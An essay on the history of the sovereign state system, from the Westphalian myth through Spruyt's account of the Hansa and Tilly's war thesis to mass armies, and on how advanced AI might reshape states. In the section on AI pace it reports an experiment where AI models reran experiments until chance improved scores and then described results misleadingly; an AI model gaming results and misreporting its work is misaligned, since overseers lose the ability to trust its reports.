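# Advanced AI and the Future of the Nation-State System

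## What the state system is, and what the Peace of Westphalia did

Almost all the land on earth, Antarctica aside, belongs to some state. A state is an organisation that claims final authority over a defined territory and the people in it. Austria-Hungary was a state until 1918, and its emperor ruled about a dozen peoples in the name of a dynasty. A nation-state is a state that justifies its rule by claiming to represent one people, or nation, as modern Poland does. A state system is a set of states that recognise one another, together with the rules and habits that govern their dealings. The present system covers the whole world, and its core is the 193 members of the United Nations.

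People have argued for decades about whether the state system is in decline. AI systems that rival people in reasoning and planning have made the question more pressing, because they may change what governments need from their populations and what other organizations can do without governments. Answering it requires an accurate account of the state system, and much of the usual account, which starts with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, is wrong.

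### The story and the treaties

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia and drew in much of Europe. In the textbook account, the Habsburg family, which supplied both the Holy Roman Emperor and the king of Spain, fought to bring all Christendom under one authority, while Denmark, Sweden, France, the Dutch and many German princes fought for each state's right to run its own affairs. The Habsburgs failed, and the Peace of Westphalia made their enemies' principle law. Every government would be supreme within its borders, all would be legally equal, and none could interfere in another's internal affairs. Scholars call this account the Westphalian model. Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known theorists of international politics, wrote that the peace "made the territorial state the cornerstone of the modern state system".

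Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, rejects nearly all of this, beginning with the war. In 1618 the Habsburgs were closer to losing central Europe than to dominating the continent. The Bohemian nobles deposed their Habsburg king, Ferdinand, and rebel troops twice reached the suburbs of Vienna in 1619. The German princes could have helped to bring down the dynasty, but those who chose the emperor, including the Protestants, unanimously elected Ferdinand.

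The outside powers that kept the war going had not been attacked either. The Danish king wanted north German bishoprics for his son. Gustaf Adolf of Sweden landed in 1630, officially to save Germany from imperial oppression, while the prince-electors were forcing Emperor Ferdinand to dismiss his best general and three-quarters of that general's troops. Cardinal Richelieu, the French chief minister, wrote in a 1632 memorandum that he aimed to ruin the Habsburgs, share in the spoils and make the French king the most powerful in Europe. Osiander admits that this sketch is a drastic simplification and that nobody knows what Gustaf Adolf ultimately wanted. But the Swedes went as far as capturing Munich, which was hardly necessary to secure their position in the Baltic.

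The textbook account is weakest on the text of the treaties, which is much less open to dispute than motives are. The Peace of Westphalia consists of two treaties of 24 October 1648, one between the Holy Roman Empire and France, the other between the Empire and Sweden. They contain nothing about sovereignty as a principle, non-intervention or a balance of power, and they do not mention the pope. They transfer some territory to France and Sweden, and most of the rest concerns the internal affairs of the Empire, a loose union of German principalities and cities under an elected emperor. The treaties did not free the Dutch, whose independence Spain recognised separately in January 1648, or the Swiss, who already ran their own affairs and wanted an imperial court to stop hearing lawsuits against the city of Basel.

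The treaties' rules on religion were close to the opposite of what the model describes. A settlement of 1555 had let German rulers choose the official faith of their lands. The treaties of 1648 took that power away by fixing each territory's religion as it had stood on 1 January 1624. They also protected private worship by minorities and made France and Sweden guarantors with a right, in theory, to intervene.

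On Osiander's reading, the peace confirmed a working alternative to sovereignty. German princes and free cities governed their own lands under a right called *Landeshoheit*, or territorial jurisdiction, which was limited by imperial law and by their agreements with local assemblies. They could make foreign alliances so long as these did no harm to the emperor or the Empire. Their subjects could and did take them to court, and the Aulic Council in Vienna, one of two imperial supreme courts, handled 2,088 cases in 1767. Complaints by local assemblies led emperors to depose the regent of Württemberg in 1693 and the duke of Mecklenburg in 1728. Most of these territories had little or no army. They lasted because their neighbours accepted a common body of law, so political units can evidently coexist for a long time without being strong or fully sovereign.

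Osiander traces the familiar story to war propaganda in which Sweden and France accused the Habsburgs of plotting a "universal monarchy". French diplomats at the peace congress were surprised how few German princes believed this. Nineteenth-century historians, who saw the unified nation-state as the proper goal of history, believed it more readily. Leo Gross, an international lawyer, then popularized the story in a 1948 article. He praised the peace as a "majestic portal" into the modern world but conceded that its terms hardly accounted for its fame. He looked for its importance in what the treaties implied, which later writers assumed the treaties had stipulated.

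Osiander dates the larger break to the French Revolution and industrialisation. New technology let central governments administer large territories closely, and it tied local economies together inside state borders. States became the separate, self-contained units described in textbooks only after these changes. If that dating is right, the state system in its strong form is about two hundred years old and owes a good deal to technology.

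### How "Westphalian" came to mean what it does

The phrase "Westphalian system" took its present meaning long after the peace itself. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, traced references to the peace through more than a century of writing on international politics and found that early writers drew different lessons from it. Many credited it with founding a community of states under law, while others stressed the independence of each state. After the First World War, several compared it to the League of Nations, since its signatories had promised to defend its terms together, by force if necessary. That reading is hard to reconcile with the present model, which is built on non-intervention.

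The range narrowed after 1945. In a 1969 essay, the legal scholar Richard Falk turned the historical event into an abstract model. He contrasted a "Westphalia conception" of world order, made up of sovereignty, territory and non-intervention, with a "Charter conception" drawn from the United Nations. Falk said openly that the historical label was for convenience and that the models were for study "whether or not they have actually existed". Many who adopted the term, especially after the Cold War, used it as a baseline for measuring how far globalisation had gone.

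Schmidt would like scholars to give up the term "Westphalian" because an idealised starting point makes any later change look bigger than it was, and because pairing the term with "post-Westphalian" suggests that all change runs along one line. Both warnings apply to claims about AI. A government that relies on foreign technology and cannot control what crosses its borders has lost something only if earlier governments could do better, and often they could not.

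### Four meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty means a claim to final authority within a territory. People use the word in several senses, and *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts the aims of "sovereign AI" programmes under the same four headings, and the last column of the table draws on its examples.

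| Sense | What it consists of | Where it appears in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | An accepted structure of authority inside the country, and the ability to make its decisions stick | Claims by Indigenous nations in Canada to own and control their data |
| Interdependence | The ability to control what crosses the border: goods, money, people, ideas, disease | European cloud services that keep data inside the European Union |
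| Westphalian | Freedom from outside authority over domestic institutions | South Korean language models, developed after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed |
| International legal | Recognition by other states as an equal that can make treaties | A guide to AI for small states that Singapore and Rwanda developed together |

Krasner's article renames the Westphalian sense "Vattelian" because the peace had almost nothing to do with it. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel and the philosopher Christian Wolff set out the principle of non-intervention in the later eighteenth century. The older name has stuck, but it does little harm if readers know its history.

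A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. Zaire in the 1990s kept its international recognition while its government lost effective control of the country. The communist states of eastern Europe were also recognized and signed treaties, but they lacked sovereignty in the Westphalian sense because the Soviet Union intervened heavily in their domestic institutions. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its own borders, yet no outside power was trying to shape its institutions. The members of the European Union have used their legal treaty-making rights to set up courts and a monetary authority that stand above them. The claim that AI "erodes sovereignty" is therefore too vague to mean much unless it specifies which kind.

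Krasner argues more broadly that governments have always breached the model. Sometimes they consent to a breach, as when they sign human rights agreements that open their conduct at home to outside scrutiny, or accept conditions on domestic policy in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund. Sometimes stronger governments threaten weaker ones until they give way, or install the rulers they want. In the nineteenth century, foreign bondholders' committees regulated financial activity in some Balkan states. Krasner finds breaches in every major peace treaty since 1648, including the settlements after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. No authority stands above states to prevent this, power is unequal, and principles such as human rights and non-intervention conflict. Krasner calls the result "organized hypocrisy", meaning a set of rules that everyone knows and that lasts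 for centuries, but that governments break when it suits them.

In *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a review of an earlier book in which Krasner made the same case, Philpott (2001) accepts the list of violations but disputes the conclusion Krasner draws from it. A list of violations does not show how weak a rule is without a count of the times governments respected it. Philpott also doubts that control over borders is a kind of sovereignty, since it is a matter of power rather than constitutional authority. The main objection is that rules about sovereignty determine which bodies count as states, as well as restraining them. Czechoslovakia had little say over who governed it after the Soviet invasion of 1968, but it remained a state, with a border and a seat at the United Nations. In 1989 its people took over that state and did not have to found a new one.

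The two positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests. Krasner shows that the rules of conduct between states have been loose. Philpott argues that membership has been much firmer, because although governments constantly meddle in one another's affairs, the target is nearly always another state.

### How nation-states spread

States are older than nation-states. E-IR's *The Evolution of the Nation-State*, a textbook chapter, describes the early modern state as a machine for making war and extracting resources. In its account, revolutionaries added the idea of a nation only at the end of the eighteenth century. By then, territorial states had outlasted most city-leagues and city-states. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt attributes this largely to territorial states preferring to deal with one another.

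*The rise of the nation‐state during the Age of Revolution* finds that older ideas of nationhood played no significant part in creating the earliest nation-states in Europe and the Americas. These states emerged from conflicts between the old regimes and new beliefs about what makes rule legitimate. Many of the conflicts turned into civil wars, and the international balance of forces mostly decided which of the new states survived.

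The model then spread as empires lost territory or broke up. Spain lost most of its American empire in the 1810s and 1820s. The Ottoman and Habsburg empires broke up after the First World War, most European colonies in Asia and Africa became independent in the three decades after 1945, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, Wimmer and Feinstein followed the territories of 145 of today's states from 1816 to the year each became a nation-state, and tested which conditions made that change more likely. A nation-state tended to appear when a shift of power let nationalists overthrow or absorb the existing regime. It was also more likely when neighbours, or other parts of the same empire, had already made the change. *The global rise of the nation-state* (2013) adds that these later cases, unlike the first ones, rarely followed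 earlier nation-building. Nationalists had a template and used it when they had the opportunity, which may help explain why some new states gained recognition long before they had much control.

Wimmer and Feinstein found no evidence that industrialisation made a nation-state more likely, which seems to conflict with Osiander's claim. But both may be true, because they concern different things. Industry could have made the first nation-states rich and strong enough to be worth copying, while local politics decided when others managed to copy them. Still, the finding is evidence against any simple rule that a new technology leads to a new form of government. The transition was also violent. Wimmer and Min, in *From Empire to Nation-State*, studied wars between 1816 and 2001 and argue that the change from one kind of state to another is itself a major cause of war.

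### Three depths of change

These histories mix together three kinds of change that differ greatly in size. In a change of power, some states gain strength relative to others but the system otherwise stays the same, as when the United States overtook Britain. In a change of rules, the same kind of units deal with one another on new terms. For example, Latin American governments championed non-intervention through the nineteenth century, and the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. The deepest is a change of unit, which replaces the kind of body that holds final authority, as when nation-states replaced empires and dynastic realms.

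By this measure, the Peace of Westphalia mainly changed the rules inside the Holy Roman Empire, with a modest shift in power. The change in the kind of political unit came after 1789 and took most of two centuries to reach the whole world.

Deeper changes are not necessarily more harmful. A change of power can kill millions of people and leave the state system intact, and a change of unit might in principle happen peacefully. But predicting a deeper change requires more evidence. A company with a larger budget than most governments would count as a new kind of unit only if it also held final authority over some people or some place. The following sections use this scale to sort the possible effects of AI.

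### AI in December 2026, and the dispute over pace

The most capable AI models can now work through long tasks as agents, planning, using software and correcting their own mistakes with little supervision. They do real software engineering, build datasets and improve a system's performance on a defined score. They are less reliable at whole jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary work from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and graded it by the group's standards for its own staff. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Capabilities also spread quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months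 earlier.

How fast this will continue depends heavily on whether AI can take over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think it soon will. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Such a system would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

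Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic is advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of that outcome by November below 4%. A miss that large is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to treat the new dates as uncertain. The forecasters also say that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors.

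*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a less impressive result from Epoch AI. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a new way of training language models. Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then described the results misleadingly. Newer models that already knew of the human method still failed to match it fully.

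These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR estimated the pace of a whole company in which people direct the work and AI does more and more of it, while Epoch tested whether AI could carry a research project from idea to result alone. A model that fails Epoch's test can still speed up a company a great deal by writing its code and running its experiments. The real disagreement is over how long people will still be needed for the rest of the work. Epoch's test settles little about that, because it covered only one invention and used models that their makers have since replaced. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast, and expect that the models' predecessors from a year ago would have scored far worse.

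## Why territorial states displaced city-leagues and city-states

However quickly AI develops, states will remain the basic unit of politics unless another kind of organisation does better at whatever keeps them dominant. Europe had such a contest between about 1300 and 1650, when kingdoms such as France and England competed with leagues of trading cities and with rich city-states such as Venice. The kingdoms did not look like obvious winners at the start.

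Hendrik Spruyt divides this history into two stages in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). First, economic change led people to create several new forms of government at about the same time. Then, much more slowly, one form displaced the others. The distinction also matters for predictions about AI, because a technology can give rise to new kinds of organisation, none of which last.

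### Three responses to the growth of trade

In the eleventh century, lords, bishops and weak kings shared authority over most of western Europe, and many of them ran their own courts and mints. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, gives figures that show what merchants faced. France had roughly 300 minters and Germany perhaps 600. Northern France followed about 300 local codes of customary law. Late medieval England had hundreds of major weights and measures, with as many as 25,000 local variations, and lords charged traders for using the local ones. Courts might settle a dispute by combat. This did little harm while most people bartered with their neighbours.

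Long-distance trade then revived, and towns grew up around it. Their merchants wanted stable money and courts that would enforce contracts. Elsewhere, some traders had worked inside an empire, such as Rome's, that covered most of their market. The empire kept the roads safe, but traders had nowhere to go if the emperor plundered them. Others had struck private deals with each lord whose land they crossed and hoped he would keep his word. Neither emperor nor pope managed to unite Europe, and by the early fourteenth century people there had built three new kinds of government.

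In France and England, kings claimed final authority over everyone inside a bounded territory. In northern Italy, about a dozen cities gradually absorbed two or three hundred self-governing towns and became city-states. German towns formed leagues to protect themselves from predatory lords. All three forms could raise more money and men than a feudal lord could, so the growth of trade explains why feudal government gave way, but not why territorial states displaced city-states and leagues.

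### What kings could do and the Hansa could not

Spruyt gives three reasons. Kings of territorial states were better at preventing free riding, where people benefit from a joint effort without contributing their share. They could also make commitments that foreigners had reason to believe. Once these advantages became visible, people under other kinds of government either joined territorial states or copied them.

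Kings had a financial interest in standardizing coinage, weights and measures, because it helped towns grow richer and pay more tax. The number of mints in France fell from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century, and the English crown ordered the use of London's weights and measures in 1317. Progress was uneven, and French kings were still issuing edicts about measures in the 1570s, but a king at least had the authority to issue them.

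The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, had neither. It was an association of 160 to 200 towns, led by Lübeck, that controlled most of the trade of northern Europe. It had no ruler and no borders. When leading towns tried to standardise weights and measures, the others refused to cooperate, often because they profited from manipulating their own. The league's assembly expected its Dutch members to follow the standards of Cologne, but they saw no reason to. Hanseatic merchants kept using Lübeck marks, Prussian marks, Rhenish guilders, Flemish pounds and Brandenburg talers. Because the league lacked common enforcement, it relied on family ties. It forbade marriage with outsiders, and a merchant who took an outsider as a business partner could lose two fingers.

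The league had the same weakness in war. It fought Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden, sometimes successfully, but each town decided how much to contribute. Saxon towns were slow to help Lübeck and its neighbours against the Danes. The Hansa could expel a member that failed to do its part, and it once briefly expelled Lübeck and Hamburg, the two towns most able to discipline the others.

Foreign governments therefore had trouble knowing whether Hanseatic towns would honor the league's promises. The league negotiated treaties as a body, but each town could choose whether to ratify them. In 1437 its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace with England, but the league insisted that they receive the English concessions anyway. In the sixteenth century English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to Hanseatic privileges. The league refused, fearing that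 the crown would use the list to target towns one by one. When England complained of piracy by Hanseatic ships, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns.

The Hanseatic League's rivals learned to exploit divisions among its towns. A Danish king once announced that certain privileges belonged to the towns around Lübeck and not to the Prussian towns, although the agreement had covered the whole league. The Prussians wrongly concluded that their partners had made a private bargain.

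Over time, towns left the Hansa for the protection of territorial princes or became independent cities, while the princes copied the administration of the larger states. During the negotiations that ended the Thirty Years' War, the German princes refused to recognise the league, but Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck took part as imperial cities. Though far weaker than the Hansa in its prime, each city had defined borders and a government that could take responsibility for its actions.

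City-states help to separate Spruyt's causes, because they shared only some of the league's defects. Venice and Florence behaved like territorial states abroad, accepting borders, keeping regular diplomats and speaking for all the towns they ruled. But they were badly divided at home. Subject towns kept their own laws, got few of the benefits of citizenship and sometimes preferred a foreign invader to their own capital. Venice apparently held back industries on its mainland to protect the city's own from competition. Most standardisation of weights and measures in Italy came only in the eighteenth century. The Hansa, which could neither govern its members nor answer for them, had lost its standing by 1648, while the city-states, which could answer for their subject towns, declined slowly until Napoleon absorbed the last of them.

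Federations do not fit this account easily. The Dutch Republic had no formal sovereign, yet it was a leading power of the seventeenth century. Spruyt attributes this to Amsterdam, which raised much of the revenue and in effect ran the country, and argues that the lack of a real central government hurt the Dutch in the long run. *Millennium of European State Formation* groups the Swiss Confederation with the Dutch Republic as a federation whose towns kept considerable autonomy. No Swiss city had Amsterdam's position, so a loose union could evidently survive in some circumstances without a dominant city.

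### The rival explanation: gunpowder and taxes

Most historians and social scientists have explained the territorial state by war. Spruyt (2007) disputes this view but summarises it fairly in *War, Trade, and State Formation*. From the fourteenth century, massed infantry and English longbowmen began to defeat armoured knights. Foot soldiers were cheap, while equipping one knight took roughly the labour of 500 commoners. But armies now needed many more men, and rulers had to pay them for longer than the forty days a year that feudal service usually provided. Siege guns, which helped the Ottomans take Constantinople in 1453, then led rulers to build low, thick and very expensive fortresses that could withstand them. To survive, rulers had to raise more taxes, which required officials. Success in war brought land and taxpayers, which paid for further wars.

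Charles Tilly, the sociologist most closely associated with the argument, compared early states to protection rackets. He placed banditry, piracy, policing and war-making on a single continuum, and stressed that rulers set up tax offices and borrowed money to win wars, not because they planned to build national states.

Scholars in this debate agree that war made governments bigger, a question Spruyt calls largely settled. They disagree about why one form of government beat the others. Before mass conscription, governments could hire soldiers, and city-states were often richer than kingdoms, so if armies had decided the outcome, the Italian city-states should have done better. Around the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland had 60% more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War,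 a century and a half later, numbered about 14,000.

Two other facts also suggest that warfare doesn't explain the outcome. Norman and French kings were already building effective administrations in the thirteenth century, before the changes in warfare that supposedly forced them to. Hundreds of tiny, militarily weak principalities and free cities lasted into the nineteenth century, while the much more powerful Hansa declined without any decisive defeat.

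In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) mapped every European state between 1100 and 1790, counting as a state any unit that had its own executive, could tax and was free of foreign occupation. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres to about 300, whereas on the war account the typical state should have grown. Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones, and gunpowder did not change that. Areas with larger urban populations tended to be divided among more states. To test whether towns were the cause, Abramson used slow shifts in temperature that made some areas better for growing wheat, and so able to feed larger towns. Doubling the urban population of a 100-by-100-kilometre square added roughly 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

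*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) matched the same borders with 346 wars between states and reached a different conclusion. The probability that two randomly chosen points in Europe lay in the same state, the paper's measure of territorial concentration, rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. Large states gained land mainly in wartime, and those that had already won land by war tended to win more. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime but less likely to in peacetime, partly because dynastic unions merged large realms. Prussia grew mostly by war, whereas France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war.

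These results are compatible because Abramson counted states, while Cederman and colleagues weighted them by area. If one kingdom conquers half a continent while the other half splits into a hundred lordships, the typical state gets smaller even as territory becomes more concentrated. Weighting by area is the better guide to which states ended up with most of Europe's land, and it supports Tilly's account of how the great powers grew. But Cederman and colleagues say that their evidence does not address the founding of states or the invention of sovereignty. Their evidence also does not explain the end of the Hansa. By Abramson's definition, Lübeck had been a state since 1226, and the league was something like an international organisation.

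Both explanations also bear on the defeat of the Swabian League, an alliance of south German towns. In 1385 the league could field more than 12,000 infantry. Three years later it lost at Döffingen to a smaller force of lords, in part because some forty town commissioners had to approve its manoeuvres. The league had the money and men that Tilly emphasises, but no one could give orders to all of its troops. Spruyt's causes therefore explain more about which kinds of organisation disappeared, while Tilly's are more useful for explaining which of the remaining states became large.

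Tilly's and Spruyt's explanations lead to different expectations about AI. In Tilly's account, states are strong because war forced rulers to tax and recruit their populations. Automation could weaken this bond between rulers and populations by making soldiers and taxpayers less necessary. In Spruyt's account, the danger to states would come from an organisation that could bind its members and keep its commitments at least as well as states do.

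### The printing press and the Catholic Church

Writers on AI often cite another precedent from the same period. Print spread literacy and new readings of Scripture, and Europe's religious unity broke up in the sixteenth century. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, 2026), Stephen Sims points out that the Catholic Church then reformed itself and became more centralised, more professional and better able to expand overseas. He expects strong states to respond to AI in a similar way. Those in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would use it to consolidate their authority and would come to resemble nineteenth-century states, while weaker governments elsewhere would lose control of much of their territory.

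The comparison suggests that centralised institutions can survive a technology that spreads information, contrary to a common assumption. It also fits Spruyt's argument, because the Church had a hierarchy that could order its bishops to change, while the Hansa could not get its members to agree on a standard weight for the pound.

It is weaker evidence that the state system will survive. The Church survived as an organisation, but it permanently lost its claim to speak for all western Christians, and it lost England, Scandinavia and much of Germany. By analogy, governments might become more efficient and more intrusive at home while other bodies take over some of the authority that only states now hold. The timing is also a problem. On Spruyt's account, the chance of a Europe ruled by the pope had gone by the early fourteenth century, more than a hundred years before Gutenberg. Print damaged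 the Church's religious monopoly after the contest over political authority had shifted to kings and cities.

Print was also available to everyone. Protestant preachers and Catholic reformers both used it, and it promoted national languages, which were useful to kings. AI is available to everyone too, so if it lets every organisation supervise its members more easily, it will not displace states unless it helps their competitors more than it helps them.

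### Companies and blocs

Companies do better on Spruyt's criteria than the Hansa did. A large AI company has a clear chain of command, keeps one set of accounts and can sign contracts that bind the whole firm. Doing more of its work with AI agents could strengthen it further, since it would have fewer employees who might shirk or leave. But agents create their own supervision problems. In Owen and Bye's experiment at Epoch AI, both models misdescribed their results, a form of free riding that a manager may find harder to spot than idleness.

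A company lacks independence. Others believe its promises largely because state courts will enforce them. It can dismiss an employee or close a customer's account, but it has no authority over people who want nothing from it. Some trading companies once governed territory, but under charters from a crown.

A bloc of states resembles the Hansa more closely, and the European Union shows how far a union can repair the league's defects. It has common courts, a monetary authority and a public list of members, and it negotiates trade agreements for all of them. It is much less able to act as one in war, because its members keep their own armies and each can usually veto a common foreign policy. AI might help a bloc check whether its members are following shared rules, but it would not make a reluctant government send troops. A bloc would displace its members only if it took final authority from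 them.

### Communities without territory

In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) regard nation-states as obsolete technology and propose replacing them with communities organised on blockchains. A blockchain is a record copied across many computers so that no single keeper can alter it. Bitcoin is the most familiar example. Members could live anywhere, and they would vote, pay taxes and hold property through "smart contracts", programs on the blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met.

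The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's "network state" is an online community that buys scattered pieces of land and then seeks diplomatic recognition. In their book, Hope and Ludlow disagree that either step is necessary. Governments already do business with companies and charities that have no seat at the United Nations. To show that a state could do without land, they imagine a United States that gives up all its territory but keeps its wealth and stations its forces on leased bases. They suggest that the 1.6 million Americans who live in Mexico would hardly notice the change.

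These communities would handle money and records far better than the Hansa did, because everyone who uses Bitcoin uses the same unit and sees the same ledger. Smart contracts would also make some promises much more credible. A government that owed reparations could lock the funds into a contract that would pay them out on schedule, whatever later politicians wanted.

AI could help enforce agreements about the physical world. A smart contract cannot detect whether troops have left a valley, so it relies on an "oracle", a source that reports outside facts to the blockchain. Hope and Ludlow suggest using AI monitoring bots as oracles. A bot could watch for one banned class of weapon and report nothing else, which would ease the fear that inspectors are spies. It could even assess how a country was treating its prisoners, and the contract would then deduct any fine from money deposited in advance.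 This would address part of the Hansa's problem, because partners would no longer depend on a member's own account of what it had done.

But it solves only part of the problem. The parties must trust whoever trained the bot and whoever controls its cameras, and Hope and Ludlow accept that oracles have limits. A contract can also seize only what someone has placed under its control. If a government mistreats prisoners, the contract can take its deposit but cannot free them. A government that values the valley more than the deposit will keep its troops there.

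Membership raises another difficulty. The paper treats the freedom to leave as a basic right, which protects people from bad rulers but also lets them leave when a large bill arrives. A ledger lists accounts, and one person may hold several of them or be impossible to identify. A government whose citizens had been defrauded would want to know who was responsible, much as English negotiators wanted the names of the Hanseatic towns. Recognition in Spruyt's sense mostly concerns identifying who is responsible, and much less the honour of a seat at the United Nations.

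Physical protection is the hardest thing for a community without territory of its own to provide. Hope and Ludlow reply that a scattered population offers little to invade, and that a community with valuable land could buy weapons, build bases and hire soldiers. They add that other communities would have reason to help, since an attack on one recorded property title threatens them all. But American bases abroad depend on agreements with governments that hold territory, and a community without any would need such agreements for everything it did. States might also not welcome a new market in private force. Spruyt notes that they gradually suppressed piracy and stopped using mercenaries because private force did not fit a world of sovereign governments. Shared interests may not be enough to make allies help, either. The Hansa's towns had a common interest in beating Denmark, but some left the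 fighting to others.

Advanced AI makes location more important in one respect. A data centre that trains or runs frontier models is a large building full of scarce chips, with a fixed address and a huge demand for electricity. Losing one does more damage than losing one copy of a ledger that is stored in a hundred countries. Whoever controls the ground can cut the power, tax the owner or send in the police, so an organisation that relies on data centres needs either an army or a friendly government. Cheap autonomous weapons could change that, but the workshops that make them and the people who operate them also have physical locations.

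Territorial states completed their victory when others imitated them, but there is little sign so far of anyone imitating an alternative to the state. Spruyt observed in 1994 that separatist movements nearly always ask for a state of their own. Srinivasan's plan to buy land and seek diplomatic recognition also copies the state. A better sign of displacement would be large numbers of people, or whole governments, giving some other kind of body authority over their courts or their defence.

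### The limits of one European case

All of this applies lessons from a single contest among three forms of political organization. Spruyt already knew which form had won when he chose his criteria for success. He tries to limit hindsight bias by asking what medieval merchants needed and by comparing forms that existed side by side, and he does not claim that the state was the best possible result. He also accepts that other factors hurt the city-leagues and city-states, including new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and, for the Hansa, migrating herring. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each factor mattered.

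Spruyt's explanation is limited to Europe, and he says it does not cover the decline of imperial China or Tokugawa Japan. He later argued that scholars of any region should still start from Europe, because the European form of state spread across the world, but he added that states elsewhere developed under outside pressure and in far less time.

Research on other regions gives mixed support to both sides. Cambridge University Press' *Beyond Colonialism* (2025) introduces a book that defends the war account in Latin America, the usual counterexample. It argues that governments there grew stronger in the nineteenth century, when they fought international wars, and stalled in the twentieth. East Asian states, according to work that Cederman and colleagues cite, formed during the first millennium mainly by copying and learning from one another. The war account also does not fit Europe after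 1918. Empires broke up, and by the end of the twentieth century territory was about as fragmented as it had been in the early 1600s. Cederman and colleagues suggest nationalism and new norms against conquest as reasons, and neither has a medieval counterpart.

When the Hansa competed with kings, no established group of states decided who could sign a treaty. A new kind of organisation now has to deal with 193 governments that benefit from the present rules, which makes displacing states harder. But the medieval contest lasted about three and a half centuries, long enough for merchants and princes to learn from experience whose promises they could trust. If AI shifts power within a few years, there may be no time for such learning, and superior force during the change could matter more than it did in Spruyt's account.

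## How states came to need their people, and what automation would change

Tilly put the need for soldiers and taxes at the centre of his account of European state-building. That need may also explain why many governments came to serve the people they ruled. Conscripts can desert, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. A ruler who depends on them can force them to cooperate, which is expensive when officials have to watch most of the population, or offer them something in return. On this view, governments in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries provided votes, schools and welfare in exchange for cooperation.

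If machines could fight and work, rulers could stop offering people anything in return for their military service and labor. Several writers on AI conclude that this would endanger democracy, and perhaps any government that looks after its citizens. Their argument assumes that, historically, rulers shared power with their people and looked after them because they needed them as soldiers and workers. The best data are on the military part of that claim.

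### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines why armies of millions appeared when they did and why they later shrank. Its data cover thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, each only while it counted as a great power. In wartime, the average army grew from about 95,000 troops in the seventeenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The mobilisation rate, which is troops as a share of the population, stayed a little below 2% for three centuries and then doubled to 3.4%.

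Their explanation is mainly about transport. An army without railways mostly lived off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops had to keep moving or starve. Trains could supply millions of men. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons let governments destroy targets without moving a large army near them.

To test this, Onorato and colleagues ran regressions on 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war. The regressions use country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries cannot drive the results. They first looked for jumps at three dates. In 1859 France made the first major military use of railways, and around 1970 cruise missiles became a practical option. The third date, 1789, tests a rival theory that the French Revolution made mass armies possible by inventing the idea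 of a nation in arms. They then added two direct measures, the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles.

| Change | Troops | Share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| After 1789 | 24,000 fewer (not significant) | 0.3 points higher (not significant) |
| After 1859 | 2.03 million more | 2.1 points higher |
| After 1970 | 1.17 million fewer | 2.0 points lower |
| Each extra 1,000 km of railway | 44,000 more | 0.02 points higher (borderline) |
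| Having cruise missiles | 427,000 fewer (not significant) | 1.3 points lower |

Controlling for railway length shrinks the 1859 jump in army size by almost nine-tenths, and the jump is no longer statistically significant. More than half of the jump in the mobilisation rate remains, so railways explain the size of armies better than the share of the population serving in them. Adding time trends and controls for population, income, literacy and democracy lowers the estimated increase associated with each 1,000 kilometres of railway only to between 32,000 and 35,000 troops.

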